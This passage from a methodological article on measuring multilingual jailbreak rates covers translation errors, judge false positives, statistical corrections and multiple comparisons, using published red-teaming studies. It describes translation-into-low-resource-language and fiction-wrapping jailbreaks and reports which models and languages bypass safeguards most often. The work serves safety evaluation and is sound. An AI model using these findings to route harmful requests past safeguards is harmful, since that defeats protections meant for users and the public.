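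| Effect | Failures in English | Failures if all translations were correct | Error in five prompts | Failures observed in translation | English and translated failures after dropping the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a gap | 2 | 2 | Softened | 7 | 2 and 2 of 45 |
| Hides a higher rate | 2 | 7 | Garbled | 2 | 2 and 2 of 45 |
| Hides a lower rate | 7 | 2 | Softened | 7 | 7 and 2 of 45 |

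In the first case, the same two requests fail in both languages, and the five softened ones fail only in translation. The observed gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for matched pairs of 1.7 to 18.3. McNemar's mid-p test gives p = 0.03, so a researcher could report a statistically significant gap that was caused entirely by translation errors.

The second case requires bad luck, because the five garbled prompts have to be the five that would otherwise have produced a bypass. If the garbling were random and the true bypass rate were 14%, five garbled prompts would remove only 0.7 bypasses on average, while five softened prompts would add about 4.3. When bypasses are rare, random errors are more likely to create a gap than to hide one. But translation errors may not be random, since slang and the names of drugs or weapons are hard to translate and are often what makes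 a request harmful.

Dropping the bad prompts removes the false gap in the first case and reveals the real one in the third. It can't recover the gap in the second case, where the remaining 45 prompts give the same result as in the first. The researcher has to retranslate and retest the five requests to tell those two cases apart.

### A procedure for a small study

A researcher can prevent most of these problems before sending any prompts to the model.

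1. Define the sampling frame, which is the full list of requests that could enter the study. Check each request against a written policy, remove harmless ones, group near-duplicates and label the harm types. Record who wrote the requests, in which language, and whether anyone selected them for success against an English-language model.

2. Choose the weights for the harm types, then draw requests at random within each type. Draw a few spares in the same way. If the frame contains near-duplicates, draw at most one from each group.

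3. Have one native speaker translate or adapt each request and another, who hasn't seen any model responses, compare it with the original. The second speaker should rate both the accuracy of the translation and whether the harmful aim survives. In a small study this check should cover every prompt. If a check of 50 randomly chosen translations out of 315 finds no errors, up to about 6% of the set, or 18 prompts, could still be wrong.

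4. Fix the exclusion rules before testing. For example, anything rated 1 or 2 could go back for one new translation, and if that also fails, a spare of the same harm type replaces the request in every language. A researcher who looks for bad translations only after seeing surprising failures will tend to remove failures and keep equally bad translations that happened to produce refusals.

5. Repeat the analysis under different assumptions about the translations. The researcher should report the gap for all tested prompts and again without those that had notable problems. If some prompts still lack a usable translation, the gap can be calculated as if all of them had failed in that language and as if none had. With two failures among 45 usable prompts and five unresolved ones, the translated bypass rate is between 4% and 14%. If English also had two failures in 50, the gap could be anywhere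 from zero to 10 points.

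## Scoring errors that differ by language

Even when a translation is faithful, a study can report the wrong bypass rate because the judge misclassifies responses. A real failure here is a response that a careful reader fluent in the language would count as complying. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. Many papers instead give the specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

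Suppose a judge reads N responses. Of these, N × true rate are real failures, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − true rate) are safe, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Adding up the flags and dividing by N gives

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different observed failure rates for them. In their example, both systems fail on 50% of requests and the judge scores 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the observed rates average 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two languages.

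### False positives when failures are rare

Suppose a model's true bypass rate is 5% in both English and Swahili, and the judge's sensitivity is 95% in both. Its false-positive rate is 1% in English and 5% in Swahili. The observed rates are

English: 0.95 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.7%

Swahili: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.5%

Swahili looks 1.7 times as risky, although the model is equally safe in both languages. Half of the Swahili flags are false.

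False positives matter more than missed failures here because there are 19 safe responses for every failure. If the judge's sensitivity in Swahili fell from 95% to 75%, the observed bypass rate would drop by only one percentage point.

A judge with the same error rates in both languages can't create a gap in bypass rates, but it makes a real gap look smaller. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, true bypass rates of 4% and 8% become observed rates of 8.6% and 12.2%, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.4.

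Testing more prompts narrows the interval around the false 3.8-point gap between English and Swahili but doesn't remove the gap. The next table assumes separate prompts in each language and uses the normal approximation.

| Prompts per language | Typical 95% interval for the gap (points) | Chance that the gap is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.4 to 9.0 | 30% |
| 500 | 0.5 to 7.1 | 62% |
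| 2,000 | 2.2 to 5.4 | Over 99% |

With 2,000 prompts per language, a researcher would almost certainly report a gap in bypass rates that doesn't exist. Matching prompts across languages doesn't help either, because each extra false positive in Swahili looks like a prompt that bypassed the safeguards only in Swahili.

### Three judges and one translation attack

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how far judges can disagree about low-resource languages. It tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. The translation attack put each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translated the responses back into English and kept the best result of the four.

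The study used three judges:

- Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier, based on human preferences between pairs of responses, gave each response a risk score and counted scores above 0.5.
- Another language model, Qwen3 30B, followed written instructions from StrongREJECT, an existing scoring method. It gave refusals a score of zero and rated other responses on how specific and convincing they were. The instructions treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal.

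The table adds up the results for the three models, which gives 150 cases per judge. The totals for untranslated English come from the published percentages.

| Judge | Successes with translation | Successes with plain English requests | Rank of translation among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 (96.0%) | 19 (12.7%) | First |
| Trained classifier | 94 (62.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | First |
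| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions | 4 (2.7%) | 12 (8.0%) | Last |

Even the direction of the gap depends on the judge. With Qwen3 as the judge, the models' measured compliance was lower for the translated requests than for the English ones, although the attacker had four attempts with translation and one in English. All 12 English successes came from Vicuna, so this reversal depends on one model.

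The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were translations. Keyword matching has the same weakness, because a translated request seldom contains a refusal phrase.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. Qwen3 wasn't always the strictest judge; it counted 56 successes out of 150 for an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, while the classifier counted none. The judges may use different definitions of success, or make different mistakes under the same definition. Only independent labels for individual responses could distinguish between these explanations, and the study had none. The 31 translations show that the classifier made many false positives, but they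 don't show that Qwen3 found all the real failures.

The closest thing to a check on the scoring is a separate experiment that sent repeated English requests to Llama 2. One author informally read the responses and found at least one success for about 42% of requests, compared with 50% when Qwen3 did the scoring, 80% with the classifier and 100% with keyword matching. Qwen3 was therefore closest to the human reading in English, but this is little evidence of how well it scores machine-translated responses.

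Taking the best of several responses also increases false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of four safe responses 18.5% of the time. A combined rate for four languages can therefore look much higher than the rate for English alone, even if the model never complies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response.

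*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* suggests that irrelevant answers can account for much of an apparent language effect. People labelled every response as safe, harmful or unrelated to the request. In single-message tests in English and four African languages, the mix of labels differed significantly by language (p < 0.001), but the share of harmful responses did not (p = 0.089). That doesn't rule out a gap in harmful responses, but a judge that counted unrelated answers as successful jailbreaks would probably have made the gap look larger.

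### How well judges agree with native speakers

Few studies check their judges in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language technology papers and found 650 that mention model judges. Only 33 of these used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

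Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 responses per language to check their GPT-4o judge. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and between 0.70 and 0.76 in seven other languages. They had no annotator for Swahili, so the Swahili results rely only on the judge.

Nawal and colleagues checked 400 responses in each of three languages. The native speaker and the judge gave the same score on a five-point scale 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speaker checked the harm labels in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

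Other checks found widely varying levels of agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, from 100 responses per language. *IndicSafe* (2026), which used four labels instead of two, checked 3,000 responses and found an average kappa of 0.63 across South Asian languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, judges usually matched human labels more than 85% of the time but did notably worse in Igbo.

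Judges can also be unreliable in languages with plenty of training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In Kiswahili they disagreed at most 5% of the time. Each institute labelled its own languages, so some of the variation may come from how strict its annotators were. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often labelled safe. Such mistakes lower the observed bypass rate.

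None of these agreement figures is enough to correct a bypass rate. If 5% of responses are real failures, a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% agrees with people 95% of the time and gives a bypass rate of 9.5%. A judge that never flags anything also agrees 95% of the time, but gives a bypass rate of zero. A study therefore needs to publish, for each language, the four counts behind its agreement figure: real failures flagged and missed, and safe responses flagged and passed.

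### Labels that change after translation

When no native speaker is available, researchers often translate the responses into English for the judge. Nawal and colleagues tested whether this changes the verdict by having GPT-4o judge the same responses in the original language and after machine translation. Some responses were answers to translated requests, and others were answers to English requests that the model had to answer in another language.

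| Language and test | Responses | Harmful in original (%) | Harmful after translation (%) | Changed to harmful | Changed to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, translated request | 163 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, translated request | 148 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Lao, translated request | 75 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole, translated request | 76 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Igbo, required answer language | 169 | 47.9 | 57.4 | 20 | 4 |
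| Swahili, required answer language | 171 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 8 | 9 |

Most of the labels that changed after translation changed to harmful, and the shift was statistically significant in both Igbo tests and the first Swahili test. The judge may miss harm in the original Igbo, or the translation may turn garbled text into fluent advice. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the original responses and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages. Without native speakers, there's no way to tell whether the higher rate from translation or the lower rate from Gemini is closer to the truth.

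Atil and colleagues judged responses without translating them because this was more accurate in their preliminary tests. Researchers who judge English responses in the original and Swahili responses in translation should at least judge a sample of the Swahili responses both with and without translation.

### Correcting the rate

If a researcher knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

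true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. In the earlier example, it gives (5.7 − 1)/(95 − 1) × 100 = 5% in English and (9.5 − 5)/(95 − 5) × 100 = 5% in Swahili, so the false gap disappears.

In practice the researcher has to estimate the error rates from a validation sample that people have checked, and the interval should include that uncertainty. Let p be the observed rate in n responses and θ the corrected rate. Let s be the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ real failures, and f the false-positive rate, estimated from m₀ safe responses. The standard error is approximately

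SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version that adds a few imaginary responses to each count, much as the Wilson interval does, and shifts the centre slightly. The next table applies it to 1,000 responses per language and a separate validation sample of 100.

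| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged, out of 1,000 | 57 | 95 |
| Safe responses flagged in validation | 1 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Real failures flagged in validation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Uncorrected rate (Wilson interval) | 5.7% (4.4 to 7.3) | 9.5% (7.8 to 11.5) |
| Corrected rate (interval) | 4.7% (1.1 to 8.9) | 4.5% (0 to 10.9) |

Correction reduces the gap from 3.8 points (interval 1.5 to 6.1) to −0.2 points. Combining the two corrected intervals as in Newcombe's method gives a range of about −6.4 to 7.1 points, so either language could be riskier.

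A bootstrap can produce a similar interval. The researcher resamples the prompts and the validation responses separately, repeats the correction each time and takes the middle 95% of the results.

The error rates must come from the language being corrected. Applying the English error rates to Swahili would give (9.5 − 1)/(95 − 1) × 100 = 9.0%, which leaves a false gap of 4.0 points, slightly larger than before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem when comparing models. On one set of biology questions, a correction with shared error rates showed the wrong model as better, with high confidence. The bias grows as sensitivity and the false-positive rate get closer, because the correction divides by the difference between them.

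### Why 100 checked responses may be too few

At a true bypass rate of 5%, a random sample of 100 responses contains about five real failures. Even if the judge flags all five, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its sensitivity extends down to 48%. At a true rate of 1%, more than a third of such samples would contain no failures, and the researcher couldn't estimate sensitivity from them.

The false-positive rate usually causes more trouble. Even if the judge flags none of 95 safe responses, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3.8%, which is close to the bypass rate the study is trying to measure. In the Swahili example, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for about 80% of the variance of the corrected rate. Testing 10,000 prompts per language instead of 1,000 would therefore narrow the margin of error for the corrected gap only from about 5.8 to 5.3 percentage points.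 By the usual formula, detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 5% with 80% power takes about 285 safe responses in each language.

Studies on other subjects have run into this limit. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked 48 responses in each of two conditions and obtained a corrected gap anywhere from −14.6 to 19.7 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. Researchers often replace negative rates with zero, but that zero isn't evidence that the model never fails.

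### Choosing which responses to check

When failures are rare, annotators who check a random sample spend most of their time on responses that the judge correctly passed. It's more efficient to check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a Swahili speaker reads all 95 flagged responses and 200 of the 905 unflagged ones, and finds 47 real failures among the flagged responses and one among the unflagged. Each unflagged response in the sample represents about 4.5 of the 905 (905/200), so the estimated total is 47 + 4.5 = 51.5 failures, a rate of 5.2%. The margin is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the Rogan-Gladen correction with 295 randomly chosen responses. That margin is rough because, with one missed failure in 200, the judge could have missed as many as 25 in all. Checking more unflagged responses would reduce that uncertainty.

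The same weights apply when calculating the judge's error rates. They lower the false-positive rate from 19% (48 out of 247) to about 5%, because the sample contains a much higher proportion of flagged responses than the full set does.

The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed them, which may have biased the human labels towards the judge's. *IndicSafeEval* also removed the names of the models and shuffled the responses. The sample should cover each model and harm type, since a judge that scores plain refusals correctly may still make errors on responses that give a warning and then instructions. A second native speaker should label some of the same responses, because the correction assumes the human labels are correct.

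If no native speaker is available, a researcher can calculate the false-positive rate that would explain the whole gap. In the test by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o failed on 8% of HarmBench requests in Bengali and 4% in English. If the English rate is correct and the judge catches every real failure in Bengali, a Bengali false-positive rate of 4.2% would explain the difference. Even if the judge made no mistakes on 100 safe Bengali responses, that would only rule out rates above 3.6%, so a gap of this size needs a larger check. In Swahili, the language with no annotator, Qwen2.5 14B failed on 44.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with none in English. The judge would have to wrongly flag almost half of all safe Swahili responses to produce that gap.

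## Comparing many languages, models and harm types

A test of six models in ten languages, including English, allows 54 comparisons with English. If every true bypass rate were equal, on average two or three of the 54 would still be significant at the 5% level. Splitting the prompts by harm type or adding attack methods multiplies the number of comparisons.

Medical researchers face this problem in subgroup analysis, when they test whether a treatment affects some groups of patients differently from others. The equivalent in jailbreak research is an interaction, where the gap in bypass rates between languages differs by model, harm type or attack method.

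### Star signs in a heart attack trial

The ISIS-2 trial (1988) tested aspirin in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 804 of 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 given a placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign to warn readers about subgroup analysis. People born under Gemini or Libra appeared to do slightly worse with aspirin than without it, while everyone else appeared to benefit greatly.

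Chance can easily produce such results. The log odds ratio for the whole trial was −0.26, with a standard error of 0.05. A group containing a twelfth of the patients has a standard error √12 times as large, or 0.17. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, such a group would show more deaths on aspirin about 7% of the time, and at least one of the twelve groups would do so about 56% of the time. Some signs will always look worse than others, so an analyst can always pick out the worst ones afterwards. *Early or First Aid Administration Versus Late or In-hospital Administration of Aspirin* divided the same patients more sensibly, by how soon they took aspirin, and found almost no difference. Those who took it within two hours of the onset of pain were 1.01 times as likely to survive as those who took it later.

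Clinical trials often include many subgroup analyses. Schandelmaier gives the example of PLATO, which compared two drugs that prevent blood clots in more than 18,000 patients. Three of its 33 subgroup analyses had p-values of 0.05 or less. If the analyses were independent and the true effect were the same in every subgroup, about 23% of such trials would have three or more p-values that low.

Another mistake is to form groups using something the treatment can change. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Is a subgroup effect believable?*, describe a trial of intensive insulin therapy in 1,200 critically ill patients. The therapy seemed to lower mortality among patients who spent at least three days in intensive care (43.0% against 52.5%) and raise it among those with shorter stays (26.5% against 18.9%). But the therapy may have affected how long patients stayed, in which case the treated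 and untreated patients within each group were no longer comparable. A language study makes the same mistake if it compares languages only on requests the model understood, because the language of a request affects whether the model understands it.

### Six models in ten languages

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models on HarmBench's 200 standard requests and AdvBench's 520 instructions. They classed English, Spanish, German and Chinese as high-resource languages, Arabic, Turkish and Korean as medium, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low. Each model received every request in plain form and with two kinds of jailbreak.

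Before comparing particular languages, a researcher can check whether a model's rates vary more than chance would explain. If x_j is the number of failures in language j, x̄ the average over the languages and n the number of prompts, the chi-square statistic is

χ² = Σ (x_j − x̄)² / (x̄ × (1 − x̄/n))

If all ten languages have the same true rate, χ² averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. On the plain HarmBench requests, Sonnet 4 had 12 failures each in English and Swahili, 10 in Turkish, 8 each in Spanish and Chinese, 5 each in German and Telugu, 4 each in Arabic and Korean, and 3 in Bengali. The average is 7.1 and the squared deviations add up to 102.9, so χ² is 102.9/6.85 = 15.0.

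| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | χ² (9 degrees of freedom) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0 (German) | 8.0 (Bengali) | 7.4 | 0.60 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.5 (Bengali) | 6.0 (English, Swahili) | 15.0 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 (English) | 47.5 (Telugu) | 172 | Below 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 (English) | 39.5 (Swahili) | 285 | Below 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 (English) | 54.0 (Bengali) | 313 | Below 0.0001 |
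| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0 (Spanish) | 49.5 (Telugu) | 202 | Below 0.0001 |

The four open models' bypass rates clearly differ between languages. For GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, a single rate for all ten languages would fit the counts reasonably well.

Atil and colleagues call English one of Sonnet's least safe languages. Sonnet's bypass rate on HarmBench was four times as high in English as in Bengali, but these were the highest and lowest rates among ten languages. If Sonnet's true rate were 3.55% in every language, the highest and lowest failure counts would still differ by nine or more in 37% of such tests. On AdvBench, Sonnet failed more often in Bengali (four times) than in English (twice). Although Atil and colleagues describe English as the safest language for open models, the evidence that English is less safe is better for Llama 3.1 70B. It failed on 27 HarmBench requests in English and 8 in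 Spanish, and on 19 AdvBench instructions in English and 5 in Spanish.

The chi-square test treats all 2,000 responses as independent, but the ten languages share the same 200 requests. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two matched groups. With k languages, T failures in total and R_i the number of languages in which request i failed,

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ (x_j − x̄)² / (kT − Σ R_i²)

The p-value for Q comes from the same chi-square distribution. If Sonnet's 71 failures all occurred on different requests, Q is 14.5. If each failing request failed in about three languages, Q is 18.6 and p is about 0.03, so Sonnet's differences between languages would be significant. GPT-4o's would be significant only if its failing requests typically failed in more than six languages. The published totals don't show how many languages each request failed in, so Sonnet's result remains uncertain.

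### A gap in one model but not in another

On HarmBench, Qwen2.5 14B failed on 13 requests in Korean and 4 in English, a significant difference by an unpaired large-sample test (p = 0.026). GPT-4o failed on 10 and 8, which is not significant (p = 0.63). A reader might conclude that the Korean gap is larger in Qwen than in GPT-4o, but neither p-value tests that. An interaction test compares the two gaps directly:

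z = (log R₁ − log R₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

R₁ and R₂ are the rate ratios for Qwen (3.25) and GPT-4o (1.25), and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of their logarithms. This gives z = 1.31 and p = 0.19. Qwen's ratio is 2.6 times GPT-4o's, but the 95% interval for that factor is 0.6 to 11.

Atil and colleagues use separate p-values to compare the effect of model size in Llama and Qwen. Across 30 combinations of language and prompt type, the larger Llama model was significantly safer than the smaller one (p = 0.04), while the two Qwen models did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). Atil and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Qwen models are closer in size. But they did not test whether the effect of size differed between Llama and Qwen, so there may be no real difference to explain.

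Detecting an interaction, such as a language gap that differs between harm types, takes many more prompts than detecting an overall gap. If the overall gap has variance V, the gap measured on half the prompts has variance 2V. The difference between the gaps in the two halves has variance 4V, so its standard error is twice that of the overall gap. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall gap therefore takes about four times as many prompts. For example, distinguishing bypass rates of 4% and 8% takes 553 separate prompts per language. If the gap were 6 points in one half of the prompts and 2 points in the other, detecting that 4-point difference would take about 2,200 prompts per language, and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 9,000.

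Whether the gap between languages differs from model to model (an interaction) can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. GPT-4o failed on 4% of HarmBench requests in English and 8% in Bengali, while Llama 3.1 70B failed on 13.5% and 38%. The ratios, 2.0 and 2.8, do not clearly differ in an interaction test (p = 0.46), but the gaps of 4 and 24.5 percentage points differ by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001).

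Sun and colleagues recommend testing interactions on the relative scale, because a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion will always prevent more events in people at higher risk. For example, a drug that reduces heart attacks and coronary deaths by 29% lowers a 5% risk by 1.5 percentage points and a 50% risk by 14.6. Similarly, Bengali might raise the bypass rates of GPT-4o and Llama by the same proportion, even if the increases in percentage points differ.

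### Judging whether an interaction is real

Sun and colleagues list 11 criteria for the credibility of a subgroup effect. The design criteria are whether the groups were defined by something measured before treatment, whether the comparison was made within one study, whether researchers predicted the effect and its direction, and whether they tested only a few hypotheses. The analysis should include an interaction test and check whether some other characteristic explains the result. The remaining criteria are whether the effect is large, whether it recurs in other studies and in closely related outcomes, and whether indirect evidence supports it.

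They suggest scepticism when the interaction p-value is above 0.1 and taking the effect seriously at 0.001 or below. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, reduced 36 candidate criteria to a short questionnaire called ICEMAN. For a single trial, it asks five questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the interaction?
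2. Did earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few possible interactions, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the grouping variable is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The user then places the claim on a scale from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance of being true) to high (more than 75%). ICEMAN gives the p-value no more weight than the other answers. Schandelmaier and colleagues call their p-value cut-offs arbitrary, and they had too few replicated claims to check whether the ratings predict which claims are true.

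The amount of text available in a language is continuous, but researchers divide it into resource classes at different points, so Bengali is low-resource in some studies and mid-resource in others. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* warns that dividing a continuous variable into categories discards information, reduces power and may introduce bias. Plotting each language's bypass rate against the amount of text avoids having to choose cut-offs.

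A difference in bypass rates between low- and high-resource languages may also have a cause other than resource level. Sun and colleagues cite a combined analysis of trials in which aspirin prevented strokes in women but not in men. The men were younger, so age may explain the difference. Similarly, low-resource languages tend to have worse machine translation and less reliable judges. A regression could include both translation quality and resource level, but with ten languages it could hardly separate their effects.

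### Correcting for many comparisons

When a study tests many gaps, a stricter threshold for each one can limit false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more real gaps. For nine tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

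The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. It compares the p-value of rank r with 0.05 × r/9, finds the highest rank that passes and counts every result up to that rank as significant. The table shows the results of both methods for Qwen2.5 14B on HarmBench, where the model failed four times in English.

| Language | Failures out of 200 | p compared with English | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
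|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Telugu | 71 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| Bengali | 31 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| Turkish | 25 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| Arabic | 15 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Korean | 13 | 0.026 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| Spanish | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
| German | 9 | 0.16 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| Chinese | 7 | 0.36 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

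The four largest gaps are significant whichever method is used. Only those four pass the Bonferroni correction, while five gaps pass Holm and six pass Benjamini-Hochberg. The Arabic gap passes Holm's threshold so narrowly that it would fail with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative.

All nine comparisons use the same English count. If Qwen's four English failures were unusually few by chance, every gap in the table would be too large. The corrections are still valid when comparisons share a count, but nine significant gaps would not be nine independent confirmations that English is safer.

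The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. A researcher who planned to compare only Bengali with English needs no correction for languages nobody tested, but one who ran all nine comparisons and reports only the largest gap must correct for all nine.

### Ranking languages

Comparing every pair of ten languages takes 45 tests. A researcher can estimate the range of ranks a language could have by counting how many languages are significantly safer and how many are significantly less safe after correcting for multiple tests. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011, no pair of languages differs significantly for GPT-4o or Sonnet 4 on HarmBench, so each language could have any rank from first to tenth.

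For Llama 3.1 70B, the data do rule out many possible safety rankings of the languages. Spanish is safest or second-safest, English is somewhere from second to sixth, and Telugu is last or second to last. These ranges come from unpaired tests, and a matched analysis might narrow them.

Atil and colleagues found that language rankings changed between models and prompt types, most for English, Telugu and Bengali. Some of this instability is noise, especially in the closed models' results on plain requests. Bengali was Sonnet's safest language on HarmBench and its second-least safe on AdvBench, but those ranks are based on three and four failures.

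Other changes are too large to be due to chance. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's gap between Bengali and English was 4 points for plain requests, 2 points for requests rewritten as logical formulas (63% in Bengali, 61% in English) and 67 points for a prompt template designed to prevent refusals (82% against 15%). Averaged over models, English was the safest language with plain requests and the least safe with the logical formulas. Telugu moved from third-least safe with plain requests to safest with both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow complicated attacks better in languages they know well. Garbled answers may also help explain the low Telugu rates, but the published rates cover only unsafe responses, so the number the judge called invalid is unknown.

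### Shrinking noisy rates

A correction for multiple comparisons changes which gaps count as significant but doesn't make the estimates any less extreme. Shrinkage makes them less extreme by pulling each language's estimated rate towards the average, more strongly when the rates are noisy. It uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that the languages' true rates come from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary.

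Sonnet's HarmBench failures provide a worked example. The variance of the ten counts is 102.9/9 = 11.4. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 6.8, so about 4.6 remains for true differences between languages. The share of the observed variance that reflects true differences is 4.6/11.4 = 0.40, and each estimate keeps that share of its distance from the average of 7.1:

English: 7.1 + 0.40 × (12 − 7.1) = 9.1 failures, or 4.5%

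Bengali: 7.1 + 0.40 × (3 − 7.1) = 5.5 failures, or 2.7%

The observed rates of 6.0% and 1.5% differ by a factor of four, while the shrunken rates differ by a factor of 1.7. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation keeps 96% of each rate's distance from the average, and the Telugu rate falls only from 49.5% to 48.3%. GPT-4o's ten counts vary slightly less than expected by chance, so the method gives every language the average rate of 5.05%. That is a sensible estimate for each language, but it isn't evidence that the true rates are equal.

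With only ten languages, the amount of shrinkage is uncertain. For Sonnet, a 95% interval for the share kept runs from 0 to about 0.82, so the shrunken English rate could be from 3.6% to 5.6% before allowing for other uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis includes this uncertainty in the interval for each language. It can also give low-resource languages their own average. This is better if there is good reason to expect them to differ, because shrinking Swahili towards Spanish would hide part of a real gap.

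### How many low-resource languages a study has

Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are the only low-resource languages that Atil and colleagues tested. The 600 HarmBench responses in those languages are the sample for a claim about those three, but a claim about low-resource languages in general has a sample of only three languages, since another study would have included different ones.

The next table compares the average rate in the three low-resource languages with the average in the four high-resource ones. The first interval is calculated as if every response were independent. The second uses one rate per language, as in an ordinary t-test on seven numbers.

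| Model | Gap (points) | Interval from 1,400 responses | Interval from seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | −0.6 to 4.0 | −1.3 to 4.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.8 | −2.8 to 1.2 | −4.4 to 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 | 17.7 to 26.8 | 0.9 to 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4 | 22.5 to 30.3 | 10.3 to 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 34.4 to 43.5 | 30.4 to 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.2 | 24.7 to 33.6 | 16.5 to 41.9 |

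Qwen2.5 7B is the clearest example of the difference. It failed on 44.5% of requests in Bengali and 47.5% in Telugu but only 17% in Swahili, the same rate as in German. A fourth low-resource language could plausibly resemble Bengali and Telugu, or it could resemble Swahili. Testing more prompts would make the Swahili rate more precise but wouldn't show what happens in Yoruba or Javanese, so narrowing the second interval substantially requires testing more languages.

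Even the second interval is valid only if the three languages are a random sample of low-resource languages. Researchers usually choose languages with available translators or good machine translation, which excludes most of the world's languages, probably including the ones that models handle worst.

### An item response model of 61 configurations

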